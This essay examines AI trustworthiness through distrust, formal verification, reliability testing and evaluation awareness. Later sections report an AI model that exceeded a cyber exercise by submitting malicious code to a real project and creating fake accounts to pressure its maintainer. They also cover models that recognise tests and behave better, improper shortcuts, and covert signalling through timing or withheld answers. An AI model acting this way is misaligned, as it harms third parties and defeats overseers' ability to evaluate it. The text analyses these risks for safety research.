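Distrust may also benefit people other than the person who feels it. Meena Krishnamurthy argued in 2015 that distrust can protect a democracy from tyranny. Drawing on Martin Luther King Jr., she defines it as a confident belief that a person, group or institution will not act justly. King did not expect those in power to grant justice unprompted, so he organised protests to force them to act. People who expect AI companies to behave badly may likewise be the ones who demand audits and read the terms of service.

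Checking of this kind is a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they help. Suppose an update to the shopping assistant overcharges each of its 100,000 users by £1, and any user could discover this with £50 worth of effort. Nobody concerned only with their own money would check, but one suspicious user who did could save the others almost £100,000 in total.

Some systems may be safe only because people keep checking them. Suppose a company could save £1 million by skipping a safety test, and would lose £10 million if anyone found out. Skipping the test pays if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If everyone stops checking because the company has a good record, that chance falls towards zero, and the record no longer predicts what the company will do.

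This is a good argument for checking, but people can check things without distrusting them. A lift inspector usually expects the brakes to work. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes research that favours "watchful trust", in which people trust an institution but oversee it closely. He also discusses proposals to build scepticism into the rules, so that auditors routinely examine every company, whatever they think of it. Both approaches require much less than Krishnamurthy's confident belief that others will act unjustly, a belief for which King had a great deal of evidence.

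Suspicious people may not be especially good at checking a system. In the 1993 experiment on complacency, the less complacent people missed more of the machine's failures. Someone who refuses to use a system also has few chances to notice when it goes wrong, though they can still vote for stricter rules.

People can check too much. According to *Baier's Hume*, Baier later counted constant vigilance and testing among the ways trust goes wrong, along with the opposite fault of not checking at all for fear of giving offence. A user who researches every purchase again after the assistant has made it loses the benefit of having an assistant.

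Avoiding a safe system altogether can do much more harm. At the rates in Waymo's own comparison, moving 100 million miles of trips from its cars to average human drivers on the same streets would put about 310 more vehicles in crashes that injure someone. Some of the injured would be pedestrians or other drivers, who had no say in the passengers' decision.

Jason D'Cruz, a contributor to *Humble Machines*, thinks people tend to overlook the harm distrust can do. Someone who avoids a good system never sees what it would have done for them, so their opinion of it can stay wrong indefinitely, whereas someone who trusts a bad system will often find out that it is bad. D'Cruz recommends what he calls humble trust, which Knowles and colleagues describe as doubting whether one's own feelings of trust and distrust are warranted, being curious about who might respond well to trust, and committing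 not to distrust the trustworthy.

D'Cruz's argument is partly about how people react, since a person may behave worse when others treat them as a suspect. This part has little force for machines, because a passenger's distrust doesn't change how a driverless car brakes. The part about missing evidence applies fully. It suggests that someone who distrusts a system should try it where little is at stake, or at least be able to name a result that would change their mind. A shopper who suspected the assistant of steering ought to reconsider if it passed the auditor's test with the thousand pairs. But if they objected to its maker's power over them, they would have no reason to reconsider, because the test doesn't measure that power.

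## Does a proof about a model hold for the system in the world?

Computer scientists argued about what a proof can show about a working program long before anyone proposed safety proofs for AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it in other work, which exposes mistakes. They thought no one would do this for the verification of a program, which might run to 20,000 lines for a 300-line program, so programmers would have to take it on faith.

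Proof checkers have largely answered this objection, because people now need only trust the checker and understand the final statement. De Millo and colleagues imagined an automatic verifier but thought it would never pass a real program. Engineers have since verified an operating system's kernel and a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. De Millo and Lipton still stood by their paper in 2021, according to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021).

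Their objection that no proof can check the step from an informal wish to a precise specification has lasted better. What people want from a program can be very complicated. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. De Millo and colleagues added that a proof is worth something only if people write the program and the specification independently, instead of adjusting each to fit the other. This worry is greater now that one AI system can write the program, the specification and the proof. If it misunderstands the task, it may make the same mistake in the program and the specification, and the proof will still be valid.

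The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them. He complained that the only options it presented were to ignore verification or to share the hopes of its most naive supporters.

Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) criticized verification on different grounds. Fetzer argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical cause whose physical effects no deduction can guarantee. By this standard, though, nobody could use mathematics to predict anything physical. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that Newton's laws also describe a simplified model, and they are accurate enough to land a man on the Moon. He thinks Fetzer's argument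 works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

Still, Fetzer's distinction helps identify how harm can occur despite a proof. A safety proof shows that a system meets a specification if certain assumptions are true. Even if the proof is flawless, harm can occur if the specification doesn't cover it, an assumption is false, or something outside the proof breaks. If the chances of harm from these three sources are at most 2%, 3% and 1%, the total chance is at most 6%, and checking the proof more carefully will not lower it.

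Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of bugs in its own code. But *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) points out that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis traces only about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

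### An incomplete specification: the attack on Wi-Fi

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved this "4-way handshake" secure in 2005. Nobody found a weakness in it for 14 years after its introduction. Then, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef described the attack now known as KRACK and found that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some version of it.

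The phone installs the new key when it receives the third message, and confirms this with the fourth. If the fourth message gets lost, the router sends the third again and the phone installs the same key a second time. Installing a key also resets a counter, which the phone combines with the key so that it encrypts every packet differently. An attacker between the phone and the router can block the fourth message to force a reset. The phone then uses the same combination of key and counter twice.

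As a simplified example, suppose a phone encrypts a digit by adding a secret digit to it and keeping only the last digit of the sum. It should use a new secret digit each time, but after a reset it uses 5 a second time. It sends 7 as 2, and later sends 3 as 8. An attacker who guesses that the first message was 7 can work out that the secret digit is 5, and then read the second message as 3.

An attacker could decrypt but not forge packets on networks with the most widely used encryption, and could do both on networks with some other kinds. Many Android and Linux devices also had a bug that made them install an all-zero key.

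The 2005 proofs correctly established that the key stays secret and that the phone and the router are who they claim to be. Vanhoef's attack is consistent with both results, since it neither reveals the key nor impersonates anyone. But the proofs did not model when a device should install the key. Wi-Fi users want their messages to stay private, and that requires more than a secret key.

Windows and Apple's iOS ignored repeats of the third message, which violated the Wi-Fi standard but protected them from the main attack, though not from a related one. Requiring proof that a device followed the standard exactly would therefore have ruled out the safer devices in favor of more vulnerable ones.

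Fixing the problem took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, found that attackers could still force some devices to reinstall keys, and recommended modelling the standard formally. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) did so with the first model detailed enough to reveal the original attack, and gave the first formal argument that the patched design is secure. A more complete proof therefore remedied the incomplete one, but people learned which detail was missing only because of an attack, and a powerful AI system might find the next such detail before they do.

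### False assumptions and unverified parts

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three programs that researchers had proved correct. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so that the service survives if one computer fails. Software of this kind is notoriously difficult to get right, because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

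| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | One specification did not stop a server from carrying out the same request twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the programs' surroundings. One of the programs, Chapar, relied on an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but it sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Suppose Ann stores the word "NA" and then replaces it with a question. Ben sees the question and stores a reply. If the network then delivers Ann's first update to a third computer again, that computer restores "NA", and someone reading from it will find Ben's reply but no question.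 The proof ruled out this error only for networks that never deliver an update twice.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching. Many of the known bugs they examined in mature, unverified programs were in the protocols. The proofs had therefore removed the kind of error that is hardest to avoid. The remaining errors were mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the edges, and a testing toolkit aimed at those edges could detect 13 of the 16. The study covered only three research prototypes and 16 bugs, so the exact proportions may not hold for other software.

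The history of CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, is similar. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on large numbers of randomly generated programs. Paulson reports that they found errors in CompCert too, but in its unverified parts.

Paulson also asked Gerwin Klein, who worked on the verified kernel seL4, what its developers still test. They test code that the proof assumes to be correct, versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, the kernel's speed and timing, and how it works with other software. They even test verified functions, to check that the specification describes what people wanted. Still, seL4 withstood the attacks in DARPA's HACMS programme, and Paulson concludes that people don't find bugs in verified code.

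Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as described. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give an example where this assumption fails in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose a proof shows that a program can never write to a certain memory cell. In a "rowhammer" attack, the program can still alter that cell by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. Engineers could add this effect to their model of the hardware, but only once they knew about it.

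This suggests that people should still test verified software, but should change what they test. Testers of ordinary software have to look everywhere, while testers of verified software can concentrate on the specification, the assumptions and the code at the edges of the verified part. This helps when that code is a few hundred lines long. It helps much less when most of what could go wrong lies outside the verified part, as with many uses of AI.

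### Specifying harm

Programmers broadly agree on what a C compiler should do, but there is no accepted formal definition of harm. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have one for the dangers people most fear from AI. He gives the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph can badly mislead people if someone attaches it to the wrong event. A specification that prohibited only false statements and faked pictures would allow this, but prohibiting everything that might mislead somebody would rule out almost everything.

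He makes a similar argument about machines that synthesise DNA, which Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to make provably safe. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, he argues, scientists would have to simulate the virus and an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also says that proving such a machine safe is far beyond today's biology, since people don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

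In a comment on a reply to these critics, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark did not mean this. In his version, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine cannot make any others. A programmer could write that specification now. The proof would stop an AI system or a terrorist from overriding the board's judgement about which sequences are harmless, but it would not show that the judgement is correct. Omohundro's version is much more practical than the one Dickson attacks, but it would guarantee less.

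### Modelling the world without knowing it exactly

Omohundro was commenting on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepts that a guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that an inexact model can still support a proof, as long as it never excludes anything that could really happen.

Suppose a heater warms a tank of water that starts at 20 degrees or less. Engineers don't know the heater's exact power, only that it adds between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. At any rate in that range, the water can't be hotter than 50 degrees after ten minutes. Ammann calls a model like this a "sound overapproximation". The proof needs only an upper limit on the starting temperature, which answers Dickson's argument that proofs about the world would require complete measurements of its starting state.

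Dickson also expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann replies that a short guarantee can be enough if a simple backup system is always ready to take over. Suppose the water must stay below 50 degrees and stops warming as soon as the heater is off. The proof then only has to cover the next minute of heating. At 46 degrees, another minute can raise the water to 49 at most, so the AI system controlling the heater can keep it on. At 48 degrees, another minute could raise the water to 51, so the backup switches the heater off.

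If a fault made the heater add 4 degrees a minute, the proof would no longer apply, so Ammann also wants monitors like those proposed for self-driving cars. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on her post, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be entirely pointless if people really had a guarantee. This seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that the monitor checks. Monitors also help prevent what De Millo and colleagues called the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe that a system can't fail remove its safeguards. For example, the designers of one programming language made no special provision for handling errors because they expected people to verify every program written in it.

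His other objection is harder to answer. He doubts that anyone can make overapproximations that are both sound and useful. Adding possibilities to a model makes it more likely to include what actually happens, but also makes it harder to prove that any action is safe. For example, a model of a street in which pedestrians may move at any speed would be sound, but no one could use it to prove that driving there was safe.

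Ammann's proposal for viruses shows this trade-off. Scientists would check whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. She acknowledges that this test would rule out some useful gene therapies. It would also miss some dangers. Dickson mentions that people can insert harmful DNA directly into cells, without the help of such a protein.

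A useful overapproximation of human psychology is hard to imagine. People can laugh at a sentence, ignore it or change their lives because of it, and if a model allowed for every response, every sentence would have to be prohibited. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how she would deal with this. Another commenter suggested assuming that no message below a certain length can manipulate anyone, and limiting how much the AI system can communicate.

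Ammann describes one way to impose such a limit. The system must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give the answer or withhold it, so each use conveys at most one bit of information beyond the answer. After 20 uses, the system could have chosen among about a million sequences of giving and withholding. Those 20 bits are very little information compared with a page of text, but nobody knows how much would be safe. The system might also send signals in other ways, such as by varying how long it takes to answer. This method works only for questions with a single correct answer, which excludes most of what people ask chatbots.

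Ammann thinks guarantees suit areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she does not consider them promising for making chatbots safe. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating. He says supporters restrict the method to closed, well-understood areas when they discuss whether it is feasible, but say current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss why the method matters. Ammann answers that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do, which is a much weaker claim than saying people could trust the system itself.

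### Networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion adjustable numbers, is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. Omohundro agrees that methods that work for simpler networks are unlikely to be practical for today's language models.

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition among tools for verifying neural networks. Each tool has a limited time to prove that a network has a certain property or to find an input that violates it. A program called α,β-CROWN has won most years. It tracks formulas and splits the inputs into smaller ranges, much like the earlier verification of a small network by hand. One of the largest networks in the competition, an image classifier, had about 138 million adjustable numbers, many times fewer than a small language model has. The properties are also modest, such as that a slight change to a photograph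 will not change the label the network gives it.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that some proofs treat a computer's numbers as exact when they are not. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit of the true answer. A network that added 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracted 16,777,216 would output 0, although a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would show that it outputs 1.

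Ammann and Omohundro want to avoid the problem by leaving the large network unverified and having a gatekeeper check a proof that each proposed action is safe, so that the size of the network doesn't matter. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model used in the proof matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

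Someone also has to show that the system in use is the one in the proof. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser could know that its circuits match the design in the certificate, or how the user of an online chatbot could know which program is answering. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic checks that can confirm that a proof belongs to a particular system. She accepts that people would then have to trust the hardware.

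Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would not give verification major help against serious threats until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. AI now writes very long proofs and verifies working software, which partly counts against his prediction. But he had expected AI to help with proofs, and thought the models and specifications were the harder part. The recent successes don't yet show that AI can provide a trustworthy model of a human body or a conversation.

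Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the people most worried about AI, say they are not demanding provably safe AI. They think a literal proof that a superintelligence would be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works. They also approve of society taking justified risks. They oppose building superintelligence because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody has ruled out a small risk. Omohundro, by contrast, maintains that any approach that works against powerful AI must use formal methods.

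### Is a proof of safety impossible?

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. *The Verification Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Rice's theorem and other results to argue that universal verification of general-purpose AI is impossible.

Rice's theorem shows that if some programs have a certain property in what they do and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose a method could determine, for every program, whether it would ever switch on a certain motor. Any program that doesn't use the motor can be changed to switch it on as a final step. The changed program switches on the motor exactly when the original program finishes. The method could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, which Alan Turing had already shown to be impossible.

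But the theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. Suppose a program outputs the requested speed, or 20 if the request is higher. A one-line proof shows that its output is never above 20. Engineers can write programs with a proof in mind, and a gatekeeper can reject any program that comes without one. The gatekeeper will sometimes reject a safe program, which makes it less useful but no less secure.

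Rice's theorem is a more serious problem for someone who wants to certify every program that an AI system might ever write. Large neural networks are hard to verify because of their size, not because of Rice's theorem. A network that performs a fixed number of calculations always finishes, so someone with unlimited time could check every input. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a similar problem of size, that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. As far as anyone knows, the time needed for the hardest cases of such a problem grows very rapidly with their size. Engineers may still be able to avoid those cases by designing systems that are easy to verify.

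Löb's theorem limits what a reasoner can prove about reasoners as strong as itself. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove the sentence "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can also prove S. For example, a system that could prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1. So no such system, if it is consistent, can prove for every S that S is true if the system proves it.

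Suppose an AI system carries out only plans it has proved safe, and is considering whether to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. To approve the successor in advance, it would need to prove that any plan the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this in general. The first system could check each of the successor's proofs as it arrives, but then it would have to keep supervising. It could also approve a successor with weaker axioms, but if every generation did this, the axioms would keep getting weaker.

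People can avoid the problem by accepting an outside assumption. For example, the proof about con-leche, the verified kernel for Lean, assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Löb's theorem does not affect a proof that a simple gate stops a car from going too fast for the road ahead, because the gate does not have to establish that any reasoning is sound. The theorem is mainly a problem for plans in which AI systems certify a long line of equally capable successors.

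Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

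In its simplest form, their argument uses a program that queries the AI system about whether the program itself will stop. If the AI system answers yes, the program runs forever. If it gives any other answer, the program stops. A yes would therefore be false, so a safe system can't give that answer, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the AI system is safe can follow this short proof, so people can solve a problem that the system can't. Its developers could build a new version that handles this program, but someone could then write a similar program that queries the new version instead.

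The proof is valid, but people have the same kind of limitation. Ann cannot truthfully say "Ann will never say this sentence", while Ben can, as long as Ann never says it. By a similar definition Ann would lack general intelligence, but that would not be a reason to trust her advice less. Panigrahy and Sharan note that a system could still solve a vast number of other problems, and that looser definitions may be good enough in practice.

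The result still holds in part when some uncertainty is allowed. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that give probabilities and count as safe if those probabilities are within 25 percentage points of the truth. If such a system always finishes its calculations, it must decline to answer about at least one program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

Their definition of safety also differs greatly from the one people apply to cars or medicines. By their main definition, a medical chatbot that made one trivial mistake in ten million answers would be unsafe, but a chatbot that controlled a pharmacy's locks and let anyone in would be safe as long as it never said anything false.

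## Can passed tests rule out rare or concealed failures?

Nobody can yet write a full specification for a chatbot or an AI agent, so people deciding whether to trust one depend mainly on tests. But a system can pass every test and still be dangerous, because its failures may be too rare for the tests to reveal, it may meet new conditions afterwards, or it may behave better during tests than in ordinary use. More testing can in principle help with rare failures, but it helps much less with new conditions or a system that recognises tests.

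### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation regulators want critical equipment on an airliner to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

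By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine, to show that a system met the limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a stricter limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A machine that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 machines at the same time would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but such computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

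Finding and fixing bugs makes software more reliable, but not quickly enough. In one program Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the limit, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

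Engineers often make reliable machines from unreliable parts by installing several and using the majority's output. Suppose three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Separate teams of programmers tend to make mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone.

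The aviation industry's guidelines dealt with this by asking for good practice in writing software instead of a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought good practice gave far less assurance than was needed. Long success in service is better evidence, but it can end suddenly. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

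Tests of an AI model are much cheaper than tests of an airliner. A laboratory could put three million questions to a chatbot, and if it answered none of them dangerously, the 3/*n* rule would put its rate of dangerous answers below one in a million. But at a rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answered a billion questions a day would still give 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Someone also has to judge the three million answers correctly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and wrote that fast computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about whether the test equipment was trustworthy had become more important.

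### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also contains a simple result about how much a record without failures can show by itself. If a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of *λ* times an hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). Someone who knows nothing about the system might start by treating every value of *λ* as equally likely.

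After *T* hours without a failure, Bayes' rule weights each value of *λ* by e^(−*λT*), the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the clean record. Over all possible rates, these weights add up to 1/*T*, so multiplying them by *T* turns them into probabilities. To get the chance of surviving another *t* hours, we average e^(−*λt*) over those probabilities:

∫ *T* e^(−*λT*) e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = *T*/(*T* + *t*)

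When *t* equals *T*, this is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, and a 10% chance of running for 9,000 more. For an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, it would need to have survived a billion already. The calculation agrees with the 3/*n* rule, since it gives a 95% probability that *λ* is below 3/*T*.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the starting assumption is unrealistic. It treats a system that fails 1,000 times an hour as no less likely than one that fails once in 1,000 hours, and engineers usually know better. But modest prior knowledge doesn't help much. In one of their examples, engineers have tested a system for 1,000 hours and want it to have an even chance of running for a million. To conclude that it does, they would need to have believed before the test that the chance was 46%, so the test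 would have raised their estimate by only four percentage points.

A developer's past successes are one source of prior belief. If all *n* systems produced by a company's methods have been reliable enough, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will be too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of an inadequate system is far too high if its failure could bring down an aircraft.

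Conservative Bayesian methods make better use of limited knowledge. Engineers don't have to give a probability for every possible failure rate. They might say only that they are 90% sure a system has no dangerous faults at all, and then assume the worst about the remaining 10%. Suppose this system passes 1,000 independent trials. If a faulty version would fail each trial with probability *p*, the chance that the system fails the next trial is

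0.1 × *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰)

The worst value of *p* is about one in 1,000, because a system that failed more often would probably have failed already, and one that failed less often would be less dangerous. With this value, the chance of failure on the next trial is about one in 25,000. Someone with no prior knowledge would have put that chance at about one in 1,000.

The improvement depends on the 90%, which itself needs evidence. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that proofs and careful design can support a belief of this kind, because they aim to show that faults are absent rather than rare. The two also complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The study by Fonseca and colleagues, which found 16 bugs in three verified programs, begins to fill that gap but is too small to give a reliable figure.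 Like the 3/*n* rule, the method assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same.

Engineers can also design a system so that its reliability is easier to establish. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how the right architecture can reduce the calculation to multiplying two probabilities. Suppose an AI driver gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 trips, and there is a 1% chance that the small verified gate between it and the controls has any fault. If the two are unrelated, a dangerous command will get through at most once in a million trips on average. Multiplying is more reasonable here than with two ordinary programs, because a gate with no faults will stop every dangerous command, however difficult the situation. But a faulty sensor counts as a fault in the gate, which makes the 1% much harder to justify.

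### When the questions, the task or the attacker changes

Every calculation so far holds only if future use resembles the tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from reliability in another. Changing the program causes similar problems, because an attempt to fix one bug can introduce a worse one.

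Even a small change to a question can make an AI model fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that required the same skill, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. But when Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times out of four, those five averaged 86%.

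If every try had a 97% chance of success, 16 in a row would succeed about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, which a tester can find by asking each question once. The rest came from questions that a model sometimes got right. If a model gets a question wrong one time in six, a tester who asks it four times still has a 48% chance of seeing only correct answers.

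Success on one question also did not guarantee success on a similar one. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes on a group of four similar questions, it usually made them on only one. The models tended to fail on the same questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of a puzzle about space, while the other three versions caused few errors. A company that had several models check one another's work would therefore face the problem Knight and Leveson found with programmers.

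These figures exaggerate how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed. The volunteers who tried one question from each group were also right only 91% of the time, even though the selection had already removed the groups that people found hardest.

The changes are bigger when a company turns a chatbot into an agent that can act by itself. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers may not predict what an agent based on the same model would do. A test might state that a company is about to replace the model. An agent at that company would have to work this out from one email among chat messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy,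 and it could run programs instead of choosing an answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, but an incident in July 2026 supports their argument.

In a cybersecurity exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and some of its usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

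Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently carried out attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. Testing it only with direct questions would have given a much too favourable impression of the model.

Attackers also change. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, would cut the guesses an attacker needs from about 3 × 10³⁸ to about 2 × 10¹⁹.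 HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

HAWK's flaw was present throughout its two years of review and was found before anyone deployed HAWK. Until then, its record showed only that experts of a certain ability, working for a certain time, had not found the flaw. The same reasoning applies to safeguards meant to stop people from misusing AI models. If they resisted every attack by testers last year, that is only weak evidence that they will resist attackers who use this year's models.

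### Systems that may recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a bridge, might act differently if it recognised that it was being tested. How much this matters depends on how likely a badly behaved model would be to pass the test.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a tendency to behave badly, and that a model without this tendency passes every test. If a bad model fails each test with probability one half, it will pass ten independent tests with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model that has passed all ten is bad is

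(0.05 × 1/1,024) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 1/1,024)

This is about 0.005%, so ten tests have cut the risk by a factor of nearly 1,000.

Now suppose that a bad model recognises 96% of tests and passes all of those, but fails half of the rest. It passes each test with probability 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, and passes all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Passing all ten tests therefore lowers the probability that a model is bad only from 5% to about 4.1%.

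About 343 tests of this kind would provide as much evidence as the ten in the first case. Even this number assumes that the model has an independent 4% chance of missing the signs in each test. If the tests all followed one design that the model always recognised, it would pass any number of them, and the probability would stay at 5%.

The 96% in the example comes from a real but much less alarming result. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended. This does not show that the model concealed anything, because it may have behaved exactly as it would have otherwise.

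The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and suspects one in 96% of tests but also in 90% of real tasks. It would then behave well in at least 90% of real tasks, so its test results would not be very misleading. They would be far more so if it suspected a test in only 5% of real tasks. To judge how much a passed test is worth, people need to know how often the model suspects a test, both in tests and in real use, and how that suspicion affects its behaviour.

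cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar distinction between evaluation awareness, which is recognising or suspecting a test, and evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way regardless. Anthropic had examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse than it really was, or by how much.

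One small experiment measured how models' behaviour changed when they were told that a task was part of a benchmark. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), two Claude models worked on a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut. Adding a mention of the benchmark to the instructions lowered the rate at which they took it from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. A model that fails 34% of the time has less than a 2% chance of passing ten such tests, but the chance rises to 48% if it fails only 7% of the time.

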